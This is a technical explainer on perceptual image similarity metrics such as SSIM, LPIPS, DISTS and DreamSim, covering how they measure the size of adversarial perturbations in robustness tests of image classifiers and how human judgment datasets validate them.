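# Perceptual image similarity metrics in tests of neural network robustness

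## Pixel distances, perturbations and what a robustness test measures

A perceptual image similarity metric is a formula that estimates how different two images look to people. Engineers developed such metrics mainly to judge compressed, restored or computer-generated pictures. Researchers now also use them in robustness tests, where they change an image and measure how much a neural network's response changes.

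Interest in robustness tests comes from the fact that a network that classifies photographs correctly will often mislabel one once someone adds a carefully chosen pattern to it, even when the pattern is too faint for people to see. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that after a decade of work networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, or at least that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. Most tests measure the size of a change by arithmetic on pixel values, which can disagree badly with how visible the change is to people.

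### Images, units and perturbations

A network receives a digital image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, for a total of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so a difference of 1 in the file becomes 1/255. The image is then a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A perturbation δ is a list of 150,528 differences added to the original image x to give the perturbed image x′ = x + δ.

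The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units (artificial neurons), and each unit combines numbers from earlier in the network into a single number, its activation. In a convolutional network, the kind used in many current metrics, a layer repeats the same small calculation at every position in the image, so its activations form a stack of maps. The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, and the network's answer is the class whose unit has the highest activation. A tester can record the response at any point in the network, for example the final label, the probability of the correct class, or the activation of one unit in a middle layer.

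Some robustness tests use random corruptions, such as noise, blur or compression artefacts, which people can see and which the tester picks without regard to the network. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, measures their accuracy on these corruptions, averaged over type and severity. Other tests use adversarial examples, for which the tester searches for the most damaging perturbation, usually by following the gradient, the direction in pixel space in which the network's error grows fastest. The score then reflects the worst case found.

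Average and worst-case performance can differ enormously. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while a deliberate search may find one. Gilmer et al. (2019), however, present evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and mistakes on noisy images are manifestations of the same phenomenon. They propose measuring error on noisy images as a check on defences that takes less computation.

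### Two measurements

A robustness test needs a measurement of the image change and a measurement of the response change. Robustness is a relation between them. Carlini and colleagues write the image change as D(x, x′), where D can be any measure of similarity, and require D(x, x′) ≤ ε for some small budget ε. They describe two common ways to score a network:

- Fix the budget, find the perturbation within it that produces the largest error, and average that error over many images.
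- Fix the error (say, a wrong label), find the smallest D that produces it, and average that distance over many images.

Neither score can be computed without choosing D, so the claim that a network is "robust to small changes" has no definite meaning on its own. Almost any network passes if ε is close enough to zero, and none passes if ε is large enough to allow pictures of entirely different things. The claim needs a threat model, which in image work mostly means the set of perturbations that the test allows. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goals and knowledge, and they argue that without a threat model a claim of robustness is usually either impossible or trivial to refute. By their standard, an attack that stays within an L∞ distance of 0.1 may be interesting, but it does not break a defence that is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of at most 1.5.

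Even with D fixed, the choice of ε can change which network looks better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plot accuracy against perturbation size and show that the curves of different networks can cross. When they moved ε away from its usual value, all ten networks tested on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, changed rank by at least two places under L∞. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places under L2. They recommend reporting the whole curve.

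Measuring the network's response is also difficult, because testers cannot try every perturbation within a budget. Instead, they run a set of attack algorithms and count the images on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack might succeed. This error depends on how thoroughly the testers searched, so a better D would not remove it.

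### Pixel distances, with an example

The usual choices for D come straight from the pixel differences δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_N, where N is the number of values:

- L∞ is the largest single difference, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²).
- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference, which equals L2²/N.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE), in decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means a smaller change.

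For images of one size and one range of values, L2, MSE and PSNR all put perturbations in the same order. L∞ can put them in a very different one. Here are four changes to a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, assuming that no value runs past the end of the range:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | MSE | PSNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 4/255 to every value | 0.016 | 6.1 | 0.00025 | 36.1 dB |
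| Add or subtract 4/255 at random | 0.016 | 6.1 | 0.00025 | 36.1 dB |
| Turn twelve black pixels white | 1 | 6.0 | 0.00024 | 36.2 dB |
| Shift one-pixel stripes sideways by one pixel | 1 | 388 | 1 | 0 dB |

Brightening the image changes all 150,528 values by 4/255, so the L2 distance is (4/255) × √150,528, or about 6.09. Turning twelve pixels from black to white changes 36 values by 1 each, so the L2 distance is √36, or 6. The twelve-pixel change is therefore slightly smaller in L2 but about 64 times larger in L∞. A viewer would probably miss the brightening without the original alongside, but would probably notice white specks on a dark background.

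Scionis and colleagues use the standard ImageNet budgets of 3.0 for L2 and 4/255 for L∞. The brightened image just fits the L∞ budget, but its L2 distance is twice the L2 budget. The image with twelve white pixels exceeds both. The L2 budget allows three pixels to change from black to white, which the L∞ budget rules out. A network can therefore be robust under one budget and fragile under the other.

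The random pattern in the table has the same distances as the brightening because none of these formulas depends on the sign of a difference. A basic adversarial attack under an L∞ budget adds or subtracts the full allowance at every value according to the sign of the gradient, which is, to a first approximation, the best single step. With an allowance of 4/255, the resulting adversarial example is as far from the original photograph as the slightly brighter version and the version with faint grain, by every pixel distance in the table.

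### Where pixel distance and appearance part

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, illustrate the problem with distorted copies of a photograph of Einstein, using pixel values from 0 to 255. A uniformly brightened copy has an MSE of 309 and a blurred copy has an MSE of 308, yet they differ obviously in quality. A copy shifted slightly to the right looks almost as good as the original but has an MSE of 871. Slightly rotated copies also have a much higher MSE than the blurred one.

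The striped image in the table is an extreme case of the same effect. Its vertical stripes alternate between black and white and are each one pixel wide, so shifting the image by one pixel flips every value. This produces an L2 distance of 388, the largest possible between two images of this size, yet the picture still looks like the same stripes. The same shift would leave a plain grey image unchanged. The pixel distance a shift produces depends on how much fine detail the image has.

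Blur can cause a large perceptual change with a small pixel distance, or the reverse. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) cites it as a large perceptual change with a small L2 distance. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) lists slight blur among the changes that can sharply increase pixel distances while the image looks the same. Blur mostly alters pixel values near edges and in fine texture, so the pixel distance depends on how much of these the image contains, while the visible effect depends on whether a viewer cares about the lost detail.

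Wang and Bovik trace these failures to assumptions built into every distance in this family. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the distance unchanged, so the arrangement of the picture has no effect. Adding the same error to a different picture also gives the same distance, although noise that stands out on a smooth cheek can be invisible on a patterned jacket. The signs of the errors do not affect the distance, and every pixel counts equally. Wang and Bovik also point out that all images with the same MSE from an original lie on a sphere around it, but how they look to a viewer depends heavily on their direction from the original, which MSE does not measure.

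Researchers still use pixel distances because they are quick to compute, exact and easy to optimize against, and because two laboratories will get the same number. Carlini and colleagues concede that such threat models are highly limited, but think that a network that fails on small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. *RobustBench* similarly calls robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient. This is a fair defence of pixel distances as a first test. It is a weaker defence of using them to claim that one network, or one unit, is more robust than another to changes that look equally large, since that comparison needs a measure of how large changes look.

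### What "perceptual" can mean

A scale of appearance could measure whether people notice a change to an image, how severe the change looks if they do, or whether they give the object in the picture a different name.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) formally and closely relates whether people notice a perturbation to how large it looks. The paper posits a true perceptual distance d*(x, x′), which is how different two images look to people, and a threshold ε* below which people cannot tell the images apart. The threshold may differ from image to image. Nobody can compute d*, so testers use an estimate instead, such as LPIPS or another metric built on a network's features.

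Both parts of this account are less precise than the notation suggests. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that whether people detect a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences. On apparent size, Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The answer depends on the context, and human judgments of similarity may not form a true mathematical distance.

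A low score on an estimate of d* also does not show that people would fail to notice a perturbation. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) studies attacks that limit the sum of absolute pixel differences, and adds a cap on how far any single value may move. On ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS of one attack's perturbations by about 68% and the median DISTS, another learned metric, by about 62%. The paper reports this as lower measured distortion, and explicitly not as evidence that people could not see the perturbations.

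A change that people cannot see will not alter what they call an object, but neither will many obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match and crops or re-films the video to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers can see the alteration but do not mind, because it is still the same match. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real security problem in which the attacker's change had to be undetectable, and did not find a compelling one.

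They also showed that robustness to one kind of change can imply little about robustness to another. They took a network for reading handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks within an L∞ budget of 0.3. They then changed only the background pixels, by any amount, which left the digit perfectly legible. The network's accuracy under this attack was 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused an error after a median of six tries.

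### Asking people

Experimenters have two standard ways to measure whether people notice a change to an image and how large it looks to them. One is the two-alternative forced choice, in which the observer must pick one of two options even when unsure. The method comes from nineteenth-century research on the senses, where it addressed the problem that some people report a faint light more readily than others. Someone who honestly reports seeing nothing may still pick the light's location correctly far more often than chance.

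For image similarity, the observer sees a reference image and two distorted versions of it, and picks the one closer to the reference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, each judgment took about three seconds. An answer ranks the two distortions by apparent size but does not show how much closer the chosen image is. Unlike the faint-light version, the task has no correct answer. Participants can choose whether to judge by colour, sharpness or shape, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a source of subjectivity.

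A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that people detect at a stated rate, often half the time. The classical procedure is to vary the size of the change, plot how often people detect it, and find the size at which the curve reaches the chosen rate. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler variant with fixed distortions. Participants saw the reference for one second, a blank gap for a quarter of a second, and then a second image for one second, and answered "same" or "different". This question has a correct answer, so it leaves less room for personal interpretation. A good metric should rank such pairs by how easily people confuse them.

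The results hold for those viewing times, and people who could flip back and forth between the two images would presumably notice more differences. A same-or-different answer also cannot show how much worse one plainly visible distortion looks than another. Neither task measures whether people can name what is in the perturbed image, which requires showing them the image and asking.

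## How learned similarity metrics compute a distance

LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim estimate perceptual distance from the features of trained networks. They came after the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and two colleagues designed by hand and published in 2004.

### SSIM, the hand-designed predecessor

SSIM compares small patches at the same place in two images. As Bezirganyan (2023) explains in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, it uses the mean pixel values to compare brightness, the standard deviations to compare contrast, and the covariance to compare structure. The covariance is high when the bright pixels of one patch line up with the bright pixels of the other. For patches 1 and 2, with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂:

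SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. *Gaussian Splatting* (2024), a review of a 3D reconstruction method, gives their usual values as (0.01R)² and (0.03R)², where R is the range of pixel values. SSIM is usually computed over an 11 × 11 pixel window that gives most weight to pixels near its centre. The score for a whole image is the average over many windows. Identical images score 1 and the lowest possible score is −1, so 1 − SSIM can serve as a distance.

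Here is what the formula gives for some of the changes discussed earlier, in one colour channel with values from 0 to 1:

| Change to the patch | MSE | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brighten a plain mid-grey patch by 4/255 | 0.00025 | 0.9995 |
| Add or subtract 4/255 at random on a plain mid-grey patch | 0.00025 | 0.79 |
| Add or subtract 4/255 at random on a texture with standard deviation 0.2 | 0.00025 | 0.997 |
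| Shift one-pixel stripes sideways by one pixel | 1 | −0.996 |

Unlike the pixel distances, SSIM distinguishes the brightening from the random grain, because the grain adds variance to a patch that had none. The same grain barely changes the SSIM score on the textured patch, where it adds only 0.00025 to a variance of 0.04. Wang and Bovik described this effect using noise on a smooth cheek and on a patterned jacket.

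SSIM still fails on the stripes. Every bright pixel lines up with a dark one, so the covariance is negative and SSIM is almost as low as it can go, even though the two pictures look the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that the designers of SSIM did not intend it for cases where geometric distortion is a large factor.

### LPIPS, step by step

LPIPS replaces the means and variances of pixels with the activations of a backbone, a network that someone has already trained for another task, usually classifying photographs. Zhang and colleagues provide versions with three backbones, called AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet. In a convolutional layer, the activations at one position, one from each map (or channel), form that position's feature vector, which describes the surrounding area of the image. The computation then goes as follows:

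1. Feed both images to the backbone and record the feature vectors at several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG).
2. Divide each feature vector by its own length, so that every vector has length 1.
3. Subtract the two images' vectors at each matching position, and multiply each channel's difference by a fixed weight.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average over all positions in the layer.
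6. Add the averages from the different layers.

As a formula:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (uₗₚ − u′ₗₚ)‖²

Here l indexes the layers and p indexes the Nₗ positions in layer l. The vectors uₗₚ and u′ₗₚ are the normalized feature vectors of the two images, wₗ is the list of channel weights, ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squares.

Take a single layer with two channels and two positions, and let the channel weights be 1 and 0.5:

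| Position | Original | Perturbed | After normalizing | Squared differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 and 0.04 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (0.447, 0.894) for both | 0 and 0 |

Position 1 contributes 1² × 0.04 + 0.5² × 0.04 = 0.05. Position 2 contributes nothing, although both of its activations doubled, because normalizing keeps only the direction of a feature vector. The layer's average over the two positions is 0.025. With a real network, the metric would add the averages from the other layers.

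If all the weights are 1, position 1 contributes 0.08. This equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two feature vectors and cos θ is 0.96. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the unweighted version a cosine distance.

The weights are learned from people's choices of which of two distorted patches looks closer to a reference patch. In the standard version, Zhang and colleagues kept the backbone fixed and adjusted only the channel weights, 1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG. During training, a small extra network took the distances from the reference to the two distorted patches and predicted which patch people would choose. The program reset any negative weight to zero after every training step, since a larger difference in a feature should not reduce the distance between two images.

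Training set about half of the AlexNet weights to exactly zero. The share was 80% in the first layer and 28% in the fifth, so the finished metric does not directly use most of the first-layer channels. Training also did little to fix the scale of the distances, because the extra network only had to predict which of two patches people would pick, and it could learn to do that from distances on almost any scale. An LPIPS of 0.1 therefore has no built-in meaning such as "just visible".

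LPIPS compares local patches. Each feature vector covers a limited area, which is larger in deeper layers, and the formula compares vectors only at matching positions. If one stretch of grass is swapped for another, the blades no longer line up and the distance can be large. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) show a photograph of grass for which LPIPS, like SSIM and PSNR, rates a JPEG-compressed copy as better than a fresh crop of the same grass, while people rate the crop as better.

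### DISTS: texture and structure as separate terms

Ding and colleagues built DISTS to tolerate such swaps. Its backbone is a version of VGG with smoother downsampling, and it adds the three colour channels of the raw image as an extra layer, for a total of 1,475 maps. For each map, DISTS computes two quantities that closely follow SSIM, except that the statistics cover the whole map instead of a small window:

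- Texture: l = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)
- Structure: s = (2σ₁₂ + c₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)

The distance is D = 1 − Σ(αl + βs), where the sum runs over all the maps and the positive weights α and β add up to 1. When the two maps are identical, l and s both equal 1 and D is zero.

The texture term depends only on a feature's average strength across the image, not on where the feature appears. To test whether these averages capture a texture, Ding and colleagues adjusted a random image until its 1,475 averages matched those of a texture photograph. The result looked similar to the photograph for a wide variety of textures.

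Suppose a map has activations 1, 0, 1, 0 for one image and 0, 1, 0, 1 for the other. The means are equal, so the texture term is 1. The covariance is the negative of the variance, so the structure term is about −1. The DISTS distance then depends on the weights, and would be 0 with all the weight on texture and about 2 with all of it on structure. The tolerance for resampled texture therefore comes partly from training, in which Ding and colleagues chose the weights both to match human quality ratings and to keep the distance small between two crops of the same texture.

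Because DISTS uses global averages, it cannot produce a map of where two images differ, as SSIM can. It also does not treat a textured region, such as a patch of grass, separately from the rest of the scene, since each mean is taken over the whole image.

### DreamSim: one vector per image

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, wanted a metric for differences in pose, layout and content, which comparisons of small patches tend to miss. DreamSim gives each image a single embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole picture. It joins the embeddings from three large vision models called DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. All three are transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them. The distance between embeddings e and e′ is:

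d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(e, e′)

Unlike LPIPS, DreamSim changes the backbones. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned them on triplets, each with a reference image and two variations, for which people had agreed on the closer variation. A triplet stops contributing to the loss once the rejected variation is farther from the reference than the chosen one by at least 0.05. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small number of trainable parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. It tuned about 0.67% of each model's parameters and worked better than full fine-tuning.

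The formula does not compare matching positions, so an object can move without necessarily producing a large distance. The metric's response depends on what the embeddings contain. Fu and colleagues tested this by altering the triplets and counting how often DreamSim still made the same choice. Flipping the reference image left to right had the least effect. Removing colour, shading or structure had a larger effect, and replacing the foreground with noise changed more choices than replacing the background. On 10,000 random triplets of photographs, similarity in overall colour predicted DreamSim's choices less well than it predicted those of LPIPS and DISTS, while similarity in the objects present predicted DreamSim's choices better. Fu and colleagues note that these tests describe the metric and not human vision.

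A robustness test with a DreamSim budget may allow a mirrored photograph that an L2 budget would rule out. DreamSim may also give little weight to a faint change in a background texture. This is reasonable for testing whether two pictures show a similar scene, but less so for testing whether someone can spot a difference.

### Squared distances and the triangle inequality

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the distance through B. LPIPS in its usual form breaks this rule because it adds up squared differences without taking the square root.

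Squared distances between feature vectors can violate the triangle inequality. For three vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, with all weights equal to 1, the squared distance between neighbours is 2(1 − cos 45°), or about 0.586, and between the outer two it is 2(1 − cos 90°) = 2. The two shorter distances add up to 1.172, which is less than 2. DreamSim's formula gives half of each value, so it also violates the inequality. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that 1 − cos violates the triangle inequality and that its square root satisfies it. With square roots, the two shorter distances in the example are 0.765 each and add up to 1.531, which is more than the 1.414 between the outer vectors.

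The failure is not limited to special angles. When one photograph fades gradually into another, the sum of the squared distances between successive frames depends on the number of frames. Doubling that number halves each step, which divides its squared distance by about four, so the sum falls by about half. With enough frames, the sum gets arbitrarily close to zero, even if the two photographs look nothing alike.

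If an attack takes ten steps in the same direction in feature space, each at a squared distance of 0.01 from the last, the final image is at a squared distance of 10² × 0.01 = 1 from the original. This is ten times the sum of the squared distances of the steps. A tester therefore has to measure every candidate image directly against the original and cannot add up the squared distances of the steps instead.

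Taking the square root never changes which of two images is closer to a reference, so the squared and unsquared distances agree equally well with human choices. But it can change which network looks more robust when a tester averages distances over images. Suppose the smallest perturbations that fool network A on two images have unsquared distances of 0.1 and 0.9, and those that fool network B have distances of 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so B looks more robust. After squaring, the average is 0.41 for A and 0.36 for B, so A looks more robust.

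DISTS is better behaved here. Ding and colleagues prove that √D satisfies all the requirements of a mathematical distance, including the triangle inequality.

### Different images at distance zero

A distance in the strict sense is zero only when two images are identical. LPIPS and DreamSim do not guarantee this, because two different images that produce the same features have a distance of zero. For the same reason, Croce and colleagues call the square-root form of the CLIP distance a pseudometric, which is a distance that can be zero between different images.

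LPIPS can lose information at several points. The backbone discards some by setting negative activations to zero and by downsampling. Normalizing discards the strength of each feature vector, as at position 2 of the worked example. A zero weight then removes a channel from the sum.

DreamSim reduces a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, to an embedding of fewer than 2,000 numbers. No continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one can give every image a different embedding.

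A perceptual metric should give zero distance when people cannot tell two images apart, so zero distance between different images is a fault only if people can see the difference. Ding and colleagues looked for such faults with a recovery test. They started from a damaged copy of a photograph, or from pure noise, and repeatedly changed the pixels to reduce the metric's distance to the original. If only the original has distance zero, a successful search should end there. With LPIPS, the search from noise recovered most of the structure and detail but left visible artefacts. With DISTS, the search recovered the photograph from both starting points.

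The LPIPS result shows that people can still see flaws in an image after a search has greatly reduced its LPIPS distance. It does not prove that the distance reached exactly zero, because the search may have stalled first.

DISTS gives any two different images a distance above zero because it includes the raw image as a layer and Ding and colleagues kept every weight on that layer at 0.02 or more during training. A visible change could still get a very small score.

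### Directions of high and low sensitivity

Most robustness tests use small perturbations, for which the formulas become much simpler. Let φ(x) be the list of all the features of image x, already normalized and weighted, and scaled so that the squared length of φ(x) − φ(x′) is the LPIPS distance. Let J be the matrix of feature derivatives: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which feature i changes as pixel value j changes. For a small perturbation δ, the features change by about Jδ, so:

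d(x, x + δ) ≈ ‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ

The matrix JᵀJ has one row and one column per pixel value and describes how sensitive the metric is to each small change to that image. For squared L2 distance, the corresponding matrix is the identity, so the metric is equally sensitive in every direction. A learned metric is far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

An image with two pixels, a and b, is enough to show how this works. Suppose the metric has two features, 10(a − b) and a + b. Then:

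J = [10, −10; 1, 1] and JᵀJ = [101, −99; −99, 101]

Suppose a metric computes two features from a two-pixel image, and the Jacobian of the features with respect to the pixels is J = [10, −10; 1, 1], with semicolons separating the rows. Raising both pixels by 0.01 changes the features by 0 and 0.02, for a squared distance of 0.0004. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 and lowering the other by 0.01 changes the features by 0.2 and 0, for a squared distance of 0.04. The two perturbations have the same L2 distance, but the squared distance under this metric is 100 times larger for the second. In a real metric, the corresponding directions are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, and each eigenvalue is the squared distance per unit of squared L2 distance along its eigenvector.

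The matrix differs from image to image because J depends on x. The same noise can therefore have a small learned distance in one image and a large one in another, whereas its pixel distance is the same in every image. Experiments are needed to test whether people notice changes most in the directions where the metric is most sensitive.

DreamSim has a matrix of the same kind, with an extra factor of ½. Its embedding has fewer than 2,000 numbers, so the features can respond to fewer than 2,000 independent directions of change at any one image. A sufficiently small change in the remaining directions, of which there are more than 148,000, has almost no effect on the distance.

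An attack limited by a learned metric will exploit the directions to which the metric is insensitive. Laidlaw and colleagues derived the small step that raises a network's error fastest while keeping ‖Jδ‖ within a fixed limit. The step is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the error. The inverse matrix most magnifies the components of g in the directions to which the metric responds least.

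In the two-pixel example, suppose the error depends only on the first pixel, so that g = (1, 0). The best step under an L2 budget changes only that pixel. The best step under the learned budget is proportional to (101, 99), which changes both pixels almost equally, because the learned metric assigns a small distance to a change shared by both. The resulting perturbation is well hidden if people also hardly notice such changes, but otherwise the learned budget favours changes that are more visible than their distances suggest. The matrix for a real image is too large to invert, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximated the step with an iterative method.

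The approximation also matters when sensitivity is calculated by dividing a unit's response change by the size of the image change. When δ is small, halving it roughly halves the response change but cuts the squared distance to a quarter, so the ratio doubles even though the unit is the same. If the squared distance is replaced by its square root, the ratio approaches a constant as δ shrinks. A sensitivity "per unit of LPIPS" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the experimenter took the square root.

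All this holds only while the features change nearly linearly as the image changes. Activations that switch on or off make the change nonlinear, and an ordinary adversarial perturbation may be large enough for the approximation to fail.

### Why numbers from different variants do not compare

LPIPS refers to several related formulas. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the learned weights, so they don't need to collect human judgments, and they take the square root of the total. If two images are 0.5 apart under their formula, the squared form without weights gives 0.25. Distances computed with learned weights have no fixed conversion to theirs, because the result depends on which channels changed.

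The two forms of LPIPS are easy to confuse. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an adversarially hardened version of the metric, defines LPIPS in the squared, weighted form. It then cites Laidlaw and colleagues for the claim that people can see a difference when LPIPS exceeds 0.5, but that threshold applies to the unsquared, unweighted form.

The weights can mean different things in a paper and in its code. The published formula multiplies each difference by its weight and then squares the result. torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.sample_similarity_lpips*, which adapts the official program, squares the difference first and then multiplies by the weight. With weights of 1 and 0.5, position 1 of the worked example would score 0.05 with the formula and 0.06 with the code. The two agree if the code's weights are the squares of the formula's, so copying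 the code's weights directly into the formula gives the wrong distance.

The backbone makes a larger difference. Bezirganyan attacked a VGG classifier and compared the resulting images with controls, which were made by adding a perturbation designed for one photograph to a different one. With a VGG backbone, LPIPS tended to give the adversarial examples much higher scores than the controls. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, which measures how far the values in one set must move on average to match the other, was 0.181. With an AlexNet backbone and the same images, it was only 0.005. *VGGT-Diff* (2026), a paper on generating new views of a scene, uses AlexNet for one set of results and VGG for another, labels each, and does not compare values across them.

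Image size affects the distance in two ways. Each unit in the backbone covers a fixed number of pixels, so it covers a smaller part of the scene when a photograph is enlarged. Averaging over positions also dilutes local changes. Suppose a distorted 64 × 64 patch, the size Zhang and colleagues used for training, has an LPIPS of 0.5 on its own. In an otherwise unchanged 224 × 224 image, the patch fills about 8% of the area, so the distance drops to roughly 0.04, ignoring effects at the border. In a 512 × 512 image it would be about 0.008. The L2 distance stays the same, and the distortion looks as strong as before to anyone who looks at that spot.

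Ding and colleagues rescale images for DISTS so that the shorter side has 256 pixels, and the DreamSim program takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. Rescaling can remove part of a fine perturbation before the metric measures it.

Errors in the range of pixel values are harder to notice. The official LPIPS program takes values from −1 to 1, but *FreeTimeGS++* (2026), a paper on reconstructing moving scenes, reports that a widely used evaluation program passes it images with values from 0 to 1. This halves the contrast of the input and systematically lowers the LPIPS scores, which makes results look better, even when PSNR and SSIM agree. The paper keeps the faulty convention so that its numbers remain comparable with earlier ones. Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*, the manual for another common implementation, describes a switch that selects between the two ranges.

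Fu and colleagues also released DreamSim variants that each use one fine-tuned backbone instead of three and run about three times as fast. In their instructions, they also allow L2 distance between normalized embeddings in place of cosine distance, which turns a cosine distance of 0.02 into √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2.

Ecosyste.ms' *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, a copy of the instructions for the official LPIPS code, lists two numbered versions of the metric and includes a request that users report which one they used. A version number alone is not enough to reproduce a value. *AudioLift* (2026), a paper on animated head models, reports version 0.1 along with the AlexNet backbone, 512 × 512 colour images, and 8-bit values divided by 127.5 and then reduced by 1. A robustness test that limits the distance to, say, 0.3 needs the same details so that another laboratory can tell which perturbations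 are allowed.

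## Human comparisons of image pairs

The case for calling LPIPS and DreamSim perceptual rests mainly on two datasets of human judgments. Zhang and colleagues collected BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity) and fitted LPIPS to part of it. Fu and colleagues collected NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity) and used it to tune DreamSim. Most judgments in both datasets are forced choices on triplets of a reference image and two altered versions of it.

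### BAPPS: small patches with low-level damage

Every BAPPS image is a 64 × 64 pixel patch. Zhang and colleagues used patches partly because no one could collect enough judgments to cover the space of whole photographs. They also wanted people to compare low-level appearance and pay less attention to what the picture shows.

Twenty of the distortions are ordinary edits such as noise, blur, JPEG compression, colour shifts and small warps, and another 308 apply two edits in sequence. Zhang and colleagues also trained 96 networks to repair damaged images, each for only one pass through ImageNet, and used their flawed outputs as distortions. Another test set contains the outputs of real software for enlarging photographs, sharpening shaky video, colouring black-and-white pictures and generating in-between video frames. None of the distortions is an adversarial example.

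Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made about 484,000 forced choices. Each training triplet received two judgments and each test triplet received five. Zhang and colleagues mixed in obvious cases to check attention, and about 90% of workers got at least 14 of 15 right.

For the just-noticeable-difference test, workers gave three "same" or "different" answers on each of 9,600 pairs. They called 27.9% of the distorted pairs "same". Each worker also saw 40 check pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise. Workers called 70.4% of the check pairs "same". Even if they spotted every noisy pair, they must have answered "different" on at least 12% of the identical ones, so a "different" answer is weak evidence that the person saw a difference.

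### How a metric earns credit

A metric picks whichever distorted patch has the smaller distance to the reference. Its credit is the fraction of raters who made the same pick, so it can't earn full credit when the raters disagree. With five raters:

| Votes | Credit for the majority's pick | Credit for the minority's pick | Expected credit for a rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
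| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

The last column is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the fraction of raters who picked one of the patches. In the 4-to-1 case, a rater is in the majority 80% of the time and scores 0.8, and is in the minority 20% of the time and scores 0.2, so the average score is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

On a test set with one triplet of each kind, the human score is 73.3%. A metric that always picks the majority's patch scores 80%, so a metric can exceed the "human ceiling" in these comparisons. On the real dataset, Zhang and colleagues report a human score of 73.9%. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) use a simulation to estimate that a metric can score at most about 80%.

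The human figure is also somewhat too high if it comes from putting the recorded votes into the formula, as Zhang and colleagues' description suggests, because the formula then includes the chance of comparing a rater with themselves. For a 4-to-1 split, the formula gives 68% agreement, but only 6 of the 10 possible pairs of different raters agree, which is 60%. With five votes per triplet, excluding self-comparisons lowers the human figure from 73.9% to about 67.4%.

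### The original BAPPS scores

Zhang and colleagues reported these percentages in 2018. The last column averages six test sets, four of which come from real software.

| Metric | Ordinary edits | Network-made distortions | Real software | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network | 60.5 | 80.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
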